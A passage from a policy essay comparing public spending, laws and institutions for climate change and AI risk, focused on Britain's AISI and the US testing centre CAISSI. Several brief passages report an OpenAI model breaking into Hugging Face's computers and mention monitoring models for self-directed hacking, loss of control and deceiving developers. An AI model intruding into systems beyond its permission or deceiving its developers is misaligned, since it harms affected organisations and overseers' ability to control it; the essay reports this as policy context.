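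Export controls are harder to classify because their purpose is mixed. The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China and controls on many other goods. Congress gave it $235 million for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's draft for 2027, summarised in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would raise that to $414 million. The stated aim is to keep valuable technology from foreign adversaries. Limiting the supply of chips could slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it could also help American companies move faster with less competition, which does little for safety. The bureau's budget is also a poor measure of the policy because much of the cost falls on chip makers that lose sales. Counting the whole agency would add more than twenty times CAISSI's budget for work that is only partly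 about AI.

Public money for developing and using AI fails the purpose test, although it is far larger. The White House pledged $5 billion in July 2026 for AI in scientific research, 500 times CAISSI's annual allocation. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, so the pledge seems to be partly a change in what existing science budgets pay for. The administration's defence plans also include a request to Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations*. Some of these projects may make AI more reliable, but including them would make the total a measure of AI spending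 in general rather than of spending on AI risk.

British priorities look different, at least in the October package. *Budget Bytes* (2026), an analysis by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, reports more than £415 million for AI security, £140 million for backing British AI companies, plus some related money for chip design, and more than £120 million for helping public services and local areas benefit from AI. These figures cover one package and leave out earlier British spending on computing and research.

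CAISI's work is only partly about AI risk. The NIST officials' presentation lists faster AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI first among the reasons for the centre's proposed $17 million increase. The later reasons include analysis of Chinese models and testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. The testing is enough to justify counting the centre, and excluding its promotional work would change the total by a few million dollars at most.

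### A low and a high total

The low total covers only British and American bodies whose main job is to test frontier AI and study its risks. The high total adds the October security package, the rest of NIST's AI work and an allowance for other governments. All figures are in millions of dollars a year, at the October 2026 exchange rate.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's planned £60 million | 81 | 81 |
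| CAISSI | 10 | 10 |
| British AI security package of October 2026 | 0 | 204 |
| Other AI work at NIST | 0 | 45 |
| Other governments and the EU (assumed) | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 91 | 420 |

The low figure is a minimum. It excludes AISI's extra £120 million because the Treasury has not said when the institute will get it, and it is based on the assumption that AISI pays for its grants from its existing budget. Adding Canada and Singapore at the rates they originally announced would raise the figure to roughly $105 million.

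The $204 million in the high total is techUK's £415 million plus the £40 million agentic unit, spread evenly over an assumed three years. If Britain spent all £455 million in one year, the high total for that year would be about $830 million. About two-thirds of the package is for biosecurity and cyber defence. Excluding those as spending on AI risk would reduce the high total from $420 million to about $290 million.

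The $80 million for other governments is a guess, based on the assumption that together they spend about as much as AISI. The high total leaves out the US export control agency, whose entire 2026 budget would raise the total to about $655 million. It also excludes private money and public spending on AI adoption.

The low total could change quickly because it depends on so few budgets. If Congress gave CAISSI the full $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act, the low total would double to about $180 million.

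## How the size of the gap depends on what is compared

Climate spending is about 300 to 22,000 times spending on AI risk, depending on which totals are compared. The climate figures below are for 2024, while the AI totals of $91 million and $420 million are based mostly on budgets for 2026 and later. The difference in years matters little because the ratios are so large.

| Climate spending in 2024 | $ billion | Ratio to low AI total | Ratio to high AI total | Question |
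|---|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | 2,008 | 22,000 | 4,800 | How does everyone's climate investment compare with government effort on AI risk? |
| Public climate finance | 763 | 8,400 | 1,800 | How much money do public institutions direct to each problem? |
| Governments' own budgets | 140 | 1,500 | 330 | How much do finance ministries choose to spend on each? |
| Grants | 134 | 1,500 | 320 | How much money goes out with no expectation of repayment? |

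The ratio of 22,000 to one is the least useful, because it includes private money for climate change but not for AI risk. The ratios for public climate finance best match the usual complaint that governments spend thousands of times more on the climate than on AI risk. These ratios still depend on how China is counted, and the 8,400-to-one ratio falls to about 5,800 to one without its state-owned firms and financial institutions. Budgets and grants overlap, since a ministry's grant to a bus operator belongs in both, so adding them together would count some money twice.

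Using the high AI total instead of the low one divides every ratio by 4.6, while counting only grants instead of all climate finance divides the ratio by 15. The ratio therefore depends more on what counts as climate spending than on which AI total is used, even though the AI figures are much rougher.

### What the money buys

Suppose a state development bank lends $100 million on commercial terms to a company building a solar farm. The company sells the electricity and repays the loan with interest, so the public ends up no poorer. The loan still adds $100 million to public climate finance, more than the whole low total for AI risk. If a government gives the same sum to an AI testing body, the body spends it on researchers, computing time and grants, and the government gets no cash back.

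Most climate money resembles the loan. Abraham and colleagues find that nearly 95% of mitigation finance goes into energy, transport and buildings, where the buyer gets something useful as well as lower emissions. Many of these purchases now make sense even if the buyer ignores the climate. The cost of solar electricity fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, and most new large renewable plants are cheaper than new fossil fuel ones.

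A rough correction is to count only what the funder gives away. If a quarter of the $51 billion in below-market loans was in effect a gift, adding that quarter to grants gives about $147 billion, and the ratios fall to about 1,600 to one and 350 to one. This removes about four-fifths of the apparent gap, but the $147 billion is probably too low because it leaves out tax credits and any subsidy in other public loans and investments.

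Spending on climate and on AI risk also differs in purpose. AI risk governance mostly pays for research, testing and enforcement. Climate policy needs these too, but they account for little of the $763 billion climate figure, which excludes research. A fairer comparison would match public climate science with public research on AI safety, and climate advisers and regulators with bodies such as AISI. No worldwide figures exist for either pair, but one country's accounts make a partial comparison possible.

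### The United Kingdom in 2025/26

Britain publishes budgets and some staff numbers for both climate change and AI risk in the same year. The gap is probably wider in most other countries, because Britain does more than most on AI risk. Mint's *AI oversight* calls Britain's AI Security Institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI, and *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a government press release, describes the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body.

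| Body or budget | £ million, 2025/26 | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and climate department, with its public bodies | 13,381 | 10,561 |
| The department alone | 3,779 | 4,700 |
| Its climate change and decarbonisation budget | 1,054 | – |
| Met Office | 310 | – |
| North Sea Transition Authority | 43 | 240 |
| Climate Change Committee | 8 | about 60 |
| AISI | 66 | over 100 technical staff |
| ARIA, all research fields | 184 | – |

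The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) runs British energy and climate policy. According to DESNZ's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the department and its public bodies spent £13.4 billion, about 203 times AISI's budget. But £4.7 billion of this went to Sizewell C, a nuclear power station under construction, and £3.1 billion went to the authority that cleans up old nuclear sites. Sizewell C could arguably be counted because it will produce low-carbon electricity, although the Climate Policy Initiative excludes nuclear power. The clean-up does nothing for the climate. Without these two items, the ratio is 85 to one.

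Two carbon storage companies that the government does not own account for another £1.4 billion. The Office for National Statistics has provisionally classified them as part of central government because of the public support behind them, so their spending appears in the department's accounts. Leaving out their spending lowers the ratio to 64 to one.

The department's budget line for climate change and decarbonisation came to £1,054 million, or 16 times AISI's budget. Most of it probably went abroad, since DESNZ also reports a record £797 million of international climate finance that year, the final year of a five-year British commitment. If all of that came from the same line, £257 million was left for domestic work, about four times AISI's budget. That figure is too narrow to represent British climate policy, because support for home insulation and heat pumps seems to come mainly under "affordable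 energy", a separate £1.6 billion line. DESNZ also spent £1.2 billion on the Renewable Heat Incentive, an older subsidy for low-carbon heating that falls outside the £13.4 billion.

The large figures come mostly from capital spending, which pays for lasting assets and made up about 86% of the DESNZ total. Riding and Hussain report in *7 things we learned from the Warm Homes Plan* that the government set aside £15 billion to upgrade five million homes, including £2.7 billion to subsidise 360,000 heat pumps. At £7,500 per heat pump, AISI's entire budget for 2025/26 would have covered 8,800 of these subsidies.

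Spending on climate science is harder to isolate. DSIT (2025) allocated £310 million to the Met Office, 4.7 times AISI's budget, but the Met Office also forecasts the weather. If a fifth of that money went to climate science, it would roughly match AISI's budget. Climate spending by UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, is a larger unknown. The funder had £8.8 billion for all subjects, and if 2% went to climate science, that would add £176 million. The total can't plausibly be 100 times AISI's budget, because that would require £6.6 billion of climate research, or three-quarters of the funder's entire budget.

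Public research on AI safety has the same problem on a smaller scale. ARIA funds some of it, but its £184 million covers all its fields, and DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows that ARIA spent only £152 million. Individual projects give some sense of scale. The AI Security Institute and its partners run the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The institute reported in February 2026 that the fund had reached £27 million. By comparison, one member of the government's climate advisory body leads publicly funded projects worth more than £10 million on peatland emissions alone.

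That advisory body is the Climate Change Committee, whose *Corporate Plan 2025 to 2028* (2025) gives it provisional funding of £8 million. AISI's budget is about eight times larger, so in this comparison AI risk receives more money than climate change. The difference in people is smaller. The committee has about 50 analysts, while AISI has just over twice as many technical staff. AISI's budget is probably larger partly because it has to pay for computing and gives grants to outside researchers. The committee can also rely on decades of climate science that others paid for, whereas AISI has to do much of the underlying research itself.

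Climate regulators are harder to match with an AI counterpart. The North Sea Transition Authority, which regulates offshore oil, gas and carbon storage, is only partly a climate body. It had 240 staff and spent £43 million, but it took in the same amount, so its net cost was zero. AISI is its nearest AI counterpart but, unlike the Authority, does not license an industry. If AISI began charging companies for its tests, its net cost could also fall to zero, and the ratio would become infinite even though AISI was doing the same work.

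These British ratios are changing. DESNZ plans only £587 million for its climate change and decarbonisation line in 2026/27, about ten times AISI's £60 million for that year. The October 2026 Budget then added £120 million for AISI. It also took £1 billion of grant money from the Warm Homes Plan to help pay for defence, according to Lyon (2026) in *The Week in Energy*. That cut is more than twice the £455 million the same Budget provided for all of AI security.

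### Effort that appears in no budget

Governments can also make others pay to cut emissions. Suppose a government charges factories £50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A factory that can avoid a tonne for £30 will do so, because that is cheaper than the charge. Emissions fall by a tonne, but public climate finance does not change. If avoiding a tonne would cost more than £50, the factory pays the charge instead. Britain does this by requiring large emitters to hold an allowance for each tonne, and DESNZ records the income and its spending in separate accounts.

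Public spending figures also leave out climate support funded through energy bills. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Budget 2026* (2026) notes that suppliers still recover the cost of older renewable energy schemes through bills, although the government took 75% of the cost of one, the Renewables Obligation, off household bills last year. If taxpayers cover that cost instead, public spending on the climate rises even though the wind farms receive the same money. Newer wind and solar farms have contracts that guarantee them a fixed price. Bill-payers make up the difference when the market price is lower, and the generators pay money back when it is higher. DESNZ credits its latest auctions of these contracts with £27 billion of private investment.

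The October Budget limits how far energy bills can fund climate policy. Until the government sets budgets for the different parts of energy costs in 2027, it will add no more policy costs to bills unless the policies lower bills or are essential for secure supplies. New climate schemes that fail this test will need tax money or have to wait. Tax funding would raise the official spending figure, while delay would leave it unchanged and weaken climate policy.

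Efficiency standards work similarly. By October 2030, private landlords in England must bring their properties up to a C on the official energy rating, though none has to spend more than £10,000 on a property. If landlords spent an average of £5,000 each on 100,000 homes, the cost would be £500 million, more than seven times AISI's budget for 2025/26. The government would pay only for enforcement and any grants landlords claimed.

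AI risk has hidden costs too, and they could be large compared with the public budgets. Companies pay staff to document their models, run legally required tests and report incidents. They may also hold back a product until it is safer. If a company expected a new model to earn $10 billion a year and delayed it by a month for extra testing, it would put off about $830 million of revenue, almost twice the high total for all public spending on AI risk. Its real loss would be smaller, because customers might keep paying for the older model and the company could use its computers for something else. Outsiders also can't easily tell a delay for safety from one that would have happened anyway.

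Other costs fall on people who have nothing to do with building AI. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lost business and emergency repairs were costs of dealing with AI risk, but no AI safety budget includes them.

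No reliable estimate exists of what all this costs. If AI companies spent or gave up $10 billion a year for safety, a fair comparison would set that amount, plus the high public total, against all climate finance, public and private. The ratio would be about 190 to one. The companies' costs would have to reach about $200 billion a year to bring it down to ten to one. The climate total would still exclude the cost of carbon charges and most of the cost of efficiency standards, so off-budget effort on AI would have to be enormous to close the gap by itself.

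### Whether money is the right measure

These sums may miss part of a government's effort on AI risk, because the field depends on rules, expertise and access to models, which a government can't simply buy. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, has agreements with the major developers for access to their systems, and has published testing software that has become an international reference point. None of these would grow in proportion to AISI's budget.

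The gap in staff numbers is roughly similar to the gap in spending, at least for the department as a whole, which suggests that spending is not a badly misleading measure. DESNZ itself, without its public bodies, spends 57 times as much as AISI and has at most 47 times as many people. The staff ratio would be lower if AISI's total included its non-technical staff.

Measured by legal authority, the Climate Change Committee is ahead of AISI, although it has an eighth of the money. The committee has duties under six separate laws, including a duty to tell Parliament every year whether the country is on course to meet its emissions targets. AISI tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange in Parliament about this voluntary approach. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's analysis before release had not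 prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review the approach. The minister replied that existing law already made a number of the images illegal. A larger budget would not have given AISI the power to block the release.

Legal powers still need people to use them. If Parliament required AISI to approve every frontier model before release, the law itself would cost almost nothing, but AISI would need enough testers to keep up with the companies' release schedules. It would have to compete with those same companies to hire them.

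## Laws, agreements and institutions for each risk

Policy attention is the share of lawmaking, summits and official agendas that an issue takes up. Institutional capacity is the staff, expertise, legal powers, independence and continuity of the bodies responsible for the issue. An issue can have a lot of policy attention and very little institutional capacity, or the reverse.

In July 2026 the American AI testing centre still had a budget of $10 million, although a House committee had just backed the bill to make it permanent. Its director resigned that month. At a hearing the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed with the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, that the centre could use more money. According to FedScoop, Kratsios said the government struggles to recruit people who can earn far more in industry.

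Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in fridges and air conditioners. The amendment rarely makes the news, but countries follow fixed schedules under it, and a permanent secretariat and a fund for poorer countries support the work.

### Counting laws, debates and summits

Researchers at the London School of Economics counted about 60 climate laws and policies worldwide in 1997 and more than 1,200 in 2017. Their database now holds several thousand documents, partly because they have broadened its scope. For AI, Stanford University's AI Index lists 204 laws passed between 2016 and 2024, 40 of them in 2024. On these numbers, legislators have moved faster on AI than they did on climate change. There were about 60 climate laws and policies nine years after the IPCC was founded, and about 200 AI laws a year after the Bletchley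 summit.

But very few of the 204 laws concern catastrophic risk. Stanford counts laws that mention AI, so a law against fake sexual images or a grant for AI teaching in schools counts as much as a safety rule for frontier models. The main laws aimed at frontier models are the EU's AI Act, statutes in California and New York, and part of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Congress seems to lack a full list of American AI laws. In February 2026, two senior Republicans on the House science committee asked Congress's audit agency for a "comprehensive review" of state and federal AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Seek GAO Review of State and Federal AI Regulations* (2026).

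The climate count is also crude because it treats the Inflation Reduction Act and a decree that sets up an advisory council as one law each. It includes some energy laws that were motivated more by worries about fuel imports than by the climate. Still, the number of laws seems informative. A 2020 study of 133 countries by the economists Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser found that each additional climate law was associated with a fall of about 0.8% in emissions per unit of GDP over its first three years, and about 1.8% after that. Nobody can run the same test on AI laws without an agreed measure of AI risk.

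Debates in legislatures are harder to compare. Stanford found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, about nine times as many as in 2016. It doesn't count mentions of climate change, so we can't tell from this figure which subject gets more attention. Many of the AI mentions are presumably about jobs, schools or chip factories.

In Congress, much of the attention to AI in 2026 took the form of letters. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) about access to AI models went to six officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, which suggests that the senators didn't know who was in charge. A week later, Representative Greg Casar led 18 members in demanding hearings with the heads of AI companies because, they said, Congress had "so far completely failed to respond" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional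 Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

Some of this attention may lead to more lasting institutions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties. The caucus plans to write bills and help Congress quickly work out what caused AI incidents. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have also discussed a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee heads are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Congress can give a select committee the power to compel testimony, which a caucus lacks because it is an informal group of members.

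The countries in the climate convention have met almost every year since 1995, and they held their thirtieth conference in Belém, Brazil, in 2025. Governments have held four summits in the AI series that began at Bletchley, the latest in New Delhi in February 2026. That is a faster start than climate change had, since the yearly climate conferences began seven years after the IPCC was founded.

But governments at a climate conference negotiate decisions under a treaty they have ratified, and they return the next year to the issues they left unresolved. AI summits produce declarations, and each host can change the subject. The New Delhi summit was only loosely about AI risk. MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with the New Delhi declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The American delegation used the meeting to promote exports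 of American AI and what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls the "rejection of global governance".

### How binding the rules are

| Rule | Main duty | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Each country sets a target every five years and reports on progress | No penalty |
| UK Climate Change Act | The government keeps emissions within five-year limits | Courts can order a new plan |
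| EU AI Act | Developers assess and reduce serious risks from the largest models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California and New York laws | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| White House accord | Six companies set up controls and audits | No legal penalty |

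The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty, but most of its provisions are not binding. A country must submit a target and report on it, but chooses the target itself and faces no penalty for missing it. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that a target must reflect a country's highest possible ambition and that a country may be breaking international law if it fails to act on its emissions. The opinion isn't binding, though national courts can draw on it.

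National climate laws can go further by letting people challenge the government in court. The UK Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to cut net emissions to zero by 2050 and stay within a series of five-year limits on the way. Campaigners challenged the government's plans for meeting these limits in court and won in 2022 and 2024, and each time the government had to write a new plan. However, courts can't make emissions fall, and Parliament can repeal the Act, as the opposition Conservatives have promised to do.

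The EU AI Act is the nearest equivalent for frontier AI. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them applies from August 2026. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market.

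On paper, this is stronger than anything in the Paris Agreement because it binds the companies directly and a regulator can punish them. Its weakness is that the developer does most of the risk assessment. The Commission needs enough specialists to tell a good assessment from a poor one, and a company doesn't need its approval before releasing a model.

The American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027 and, from that date, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. California allows 15 days for incident reports, or one day if lives are in immediate danger.

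How much these reports will reveal depends on what counts as an incident. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's break-in to another company's computers that hurt no one, like the one by OpenAI's model, might not count unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that pointed to a much greater danger.

New York is also setting up a testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and the use of a $500 million computing partnership. According to Engadget, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it won't see models before release. Congress could still override the state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and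 audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Her Republican co-author, Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might hack into systems by themselves. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

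The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to complete their work.

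Trump called the accord "morally binding". It isn't legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the signing but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Associated Press reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies keep their word.

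Under the accord, each company sets its own internal standards, much as each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement. But countries must publish their targets and emissions, so anyone can add up the pledges and compare them with the Paris limits. The accord's auditor gives its findings to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company keeps its promise.

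The accord could still make legislation more likely. The signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and a company that has already hired auditors has less reason to fight a law requiring them. But lawmakers can also treat voluntary pledges as a reason to wait.

### Scientific panels

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Its scientists are volunteers who review published studies, and it does no research of its own. The first volume of its latest full assessment had 234 authors and drew on more than 14,000 papers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This is slow and can soften the wording, but a government that has approved every sentence finds it hard to dispute the science later. A full assessment takes five to seven years.

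AI has two counterparts. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report on the evidence, without recommending policies. In the February 2026 vote to appoint them, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against. The panel published its first report in July 2026, less than a year after its creation, while the IPCC took two years to publish its first.

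The other counterpart is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the more than 100 experts who contribute to it, and AISI provides the secretariat. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The report covers general-purpose AI and its risks, so it is closer to the subject of AI risk than the UN panel, which has a broader remit. The UN panel has a firmer mandate because it comes from a vote of the General Assembly rather than from a summit whose hosts change. The United States backed the first edition of the report but not the second.

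An AI report that took six years, as the IPCC's do, would describe systems no longer in use. But publishing every year has a drawback, because governments don't approve the AI Safety Report line by line and so have less of a stake in its conclusions. The report also has far less published research to draw on than the IPCC does. AI companies hold much of the evidence, whereas climate scientists don't depend on oil companies for the temperature record.

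### A secretariat and a meeting

The UN climate secretariat in Bonn has about 450 staff and a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027. It organises the yearly conference, collects countries' reports on their emissions and arranges for experts to review them, but it can't punish anyone. It is useful mostly because governments must report repeatedly on the same subject, in roughly the same format, whether or not climate change is in the news.

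AI has no treaty, so it has no treaty secretariat. The closest match is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the scientific panel. Governments, companies and researchers will meet there regularly to discuss AI and hear from the panel. The first two sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussion after each session. Governments take on no duties there, and nobody reviews what they have done since the last session.

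Even so, the Dialogue is useful because every UN member can attend it, which was not true of the Bletchley summit. Countries that don't build frontier models but would suffer from an accident have few other places to object. A similar discussion also preceded the climate convention. But the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, has rejected global governance of AI and opposed the panel that informs the Dialogue.

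### National bodies

| | US Environmental Protection Agency | UK Climate Change Committee | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,400 after cuts in 2025, for all its work | About 60 | Over 100 technical staff | About 40, if all its money went on staff at $250,000 each |
| Expertise | Engineers, lawyers and scientists, though it closed its research office in 2025 | About 50 analysts | Tests models before release | Tests models before release, but struggles to compete on pay |
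| Legal powers | Sets and enforces pollution limits | Advises; ministers must reply to its reports | None over companies | None over companies |
| Independence | President appoints its head | Separate body under its own law | Part of a ministry | Part of NIST, and informally reports to the White House |
| Continuity | Since 1970 | Since 2008 | Since 2023 | Since 2023, renamed twice |

Of the bodies compared here, only the US Environmental Protection Agency can compel companies to act, but its other advantages give it little protection when the government changes direction. A president can replace its head on the first day in office, and in February 2026 the agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars. The UK's Climate Change Committee is much smaller and can't set limits, but ministers couldn't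 abolish it without Parliament's approval.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the most expertise of the AI bodies. Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They understand frontier models because they have helped to build or govern them, but their backgrounds also expose AISI to the charge that it is too close to the industry. It relies on the companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. In June 2026 it had only an interim director, who had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ, but its work appears to have continued normally, and in July it published test results for leading Chinese models.

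CAISSI has similar tasks and a much smaller budget, but some of its other duties could conflict with testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the government, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. If its tests showed that a model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could use them to justify the kind of rule the centre is meant to oppose.

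### How CAISSI lost its directors and its voice

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Biden-era institute in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new version "pro-innovation, pro-science". The renamed centre kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Its troubles in 2026 began in April, when Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became its director. The White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had only then realised he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company, and some officials believed this was why he was removed. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him about a week later.

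The next issue was who would control the centre's work. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order under which companies can let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, Newsday reports. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design classified tests, although the centre was already testing models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

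A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. In May, White House officials had also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre continued testing models internally. The Hindustan Times ran the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It describes a struggle inside the government in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a larger role for security, other officials resented the duplication, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power.

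There is a reasonable argument for more secrecy, since a detailed public report on how well a model can break into power stations might help an attacker, and the NSA knows more about cyber attacks than a standards agency does. But CISA, another of the three agencies, was poorly equipped to take on the work. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, it had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

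Objections came from both parties. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible". In his letter, he argued that public results help researchers, and said the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led advocates in asking Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models, which was still confidential three months after the order.

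The centre did not stop publishing completely in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. So the halt either had exceptions or was not total at first. Tellingly, both reports were about foreign competitors. Even the centre's work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. In a letter to Lutnick, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China complains that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, although evaluating them was part of its task under Trump's AI plan (Khanna, 2026).

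Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. The Commerce Department said that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head while keeping that job. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

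By then the White House had moved closer to running the centre. CNA carried a report on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research.

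Critics fear that political staff could now alter or suppress awkward findings to please the industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A test result that reaches the president's advisers the same day is more useful to the government than one in a report that nobody reads, but the public and other researchers can't check it. Informal reporting lines are also fragile. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Cairncross lost his job later in November, so one of the two officials meant to oversee the centre's staff was gone within weeks of the plan becoming public.

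The House bill to make the centre permanent, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would solve only part of this. The June draft would give the centre its fourth name, include its director in White House discussions of AI policy and allow up to 15 specialists to earn as much as the vice president. The centre could choose whether to publish test results, but would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied. No government could use that information to regulate the company. The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules, and the law would expire after five years.

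### American withdrawals from climate bodies

Climate institutions are older and larger than those for AI, but the Trump administration is pulling the United States out of many of them. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the country to leave the Paris Agreement, and the exit took effect a year later. In January 2026 he announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. No other country has left the convention. The administration also dismissed the roughly 400 volunteers who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, a report that federal law requires.

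The international bodies have kept operating because the United States was one member among almost 200. It used to owe about a fifth of the climate secretariat's core budget, and Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, offered to cover the missing contribution. American scientists can still write for the IPCC if someone other than their government nominates and pays for them. CAISSI belongs to a single government, so its public work largely stopped when a few officials in that government changed their minds.

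Treaties also slow a government's withdrawal. A country must give a year's notice before leaving either the Paris Agreement or the convention, whereas the White House removed the head of its AI testing centre in four days. Leaving the convention may do more lasting harm than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can join the agreement. President Biden brought the United States back into the agreement within 30 days in 2021, but lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, without another Senate vote.

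## When a gap in spending is an imbalance

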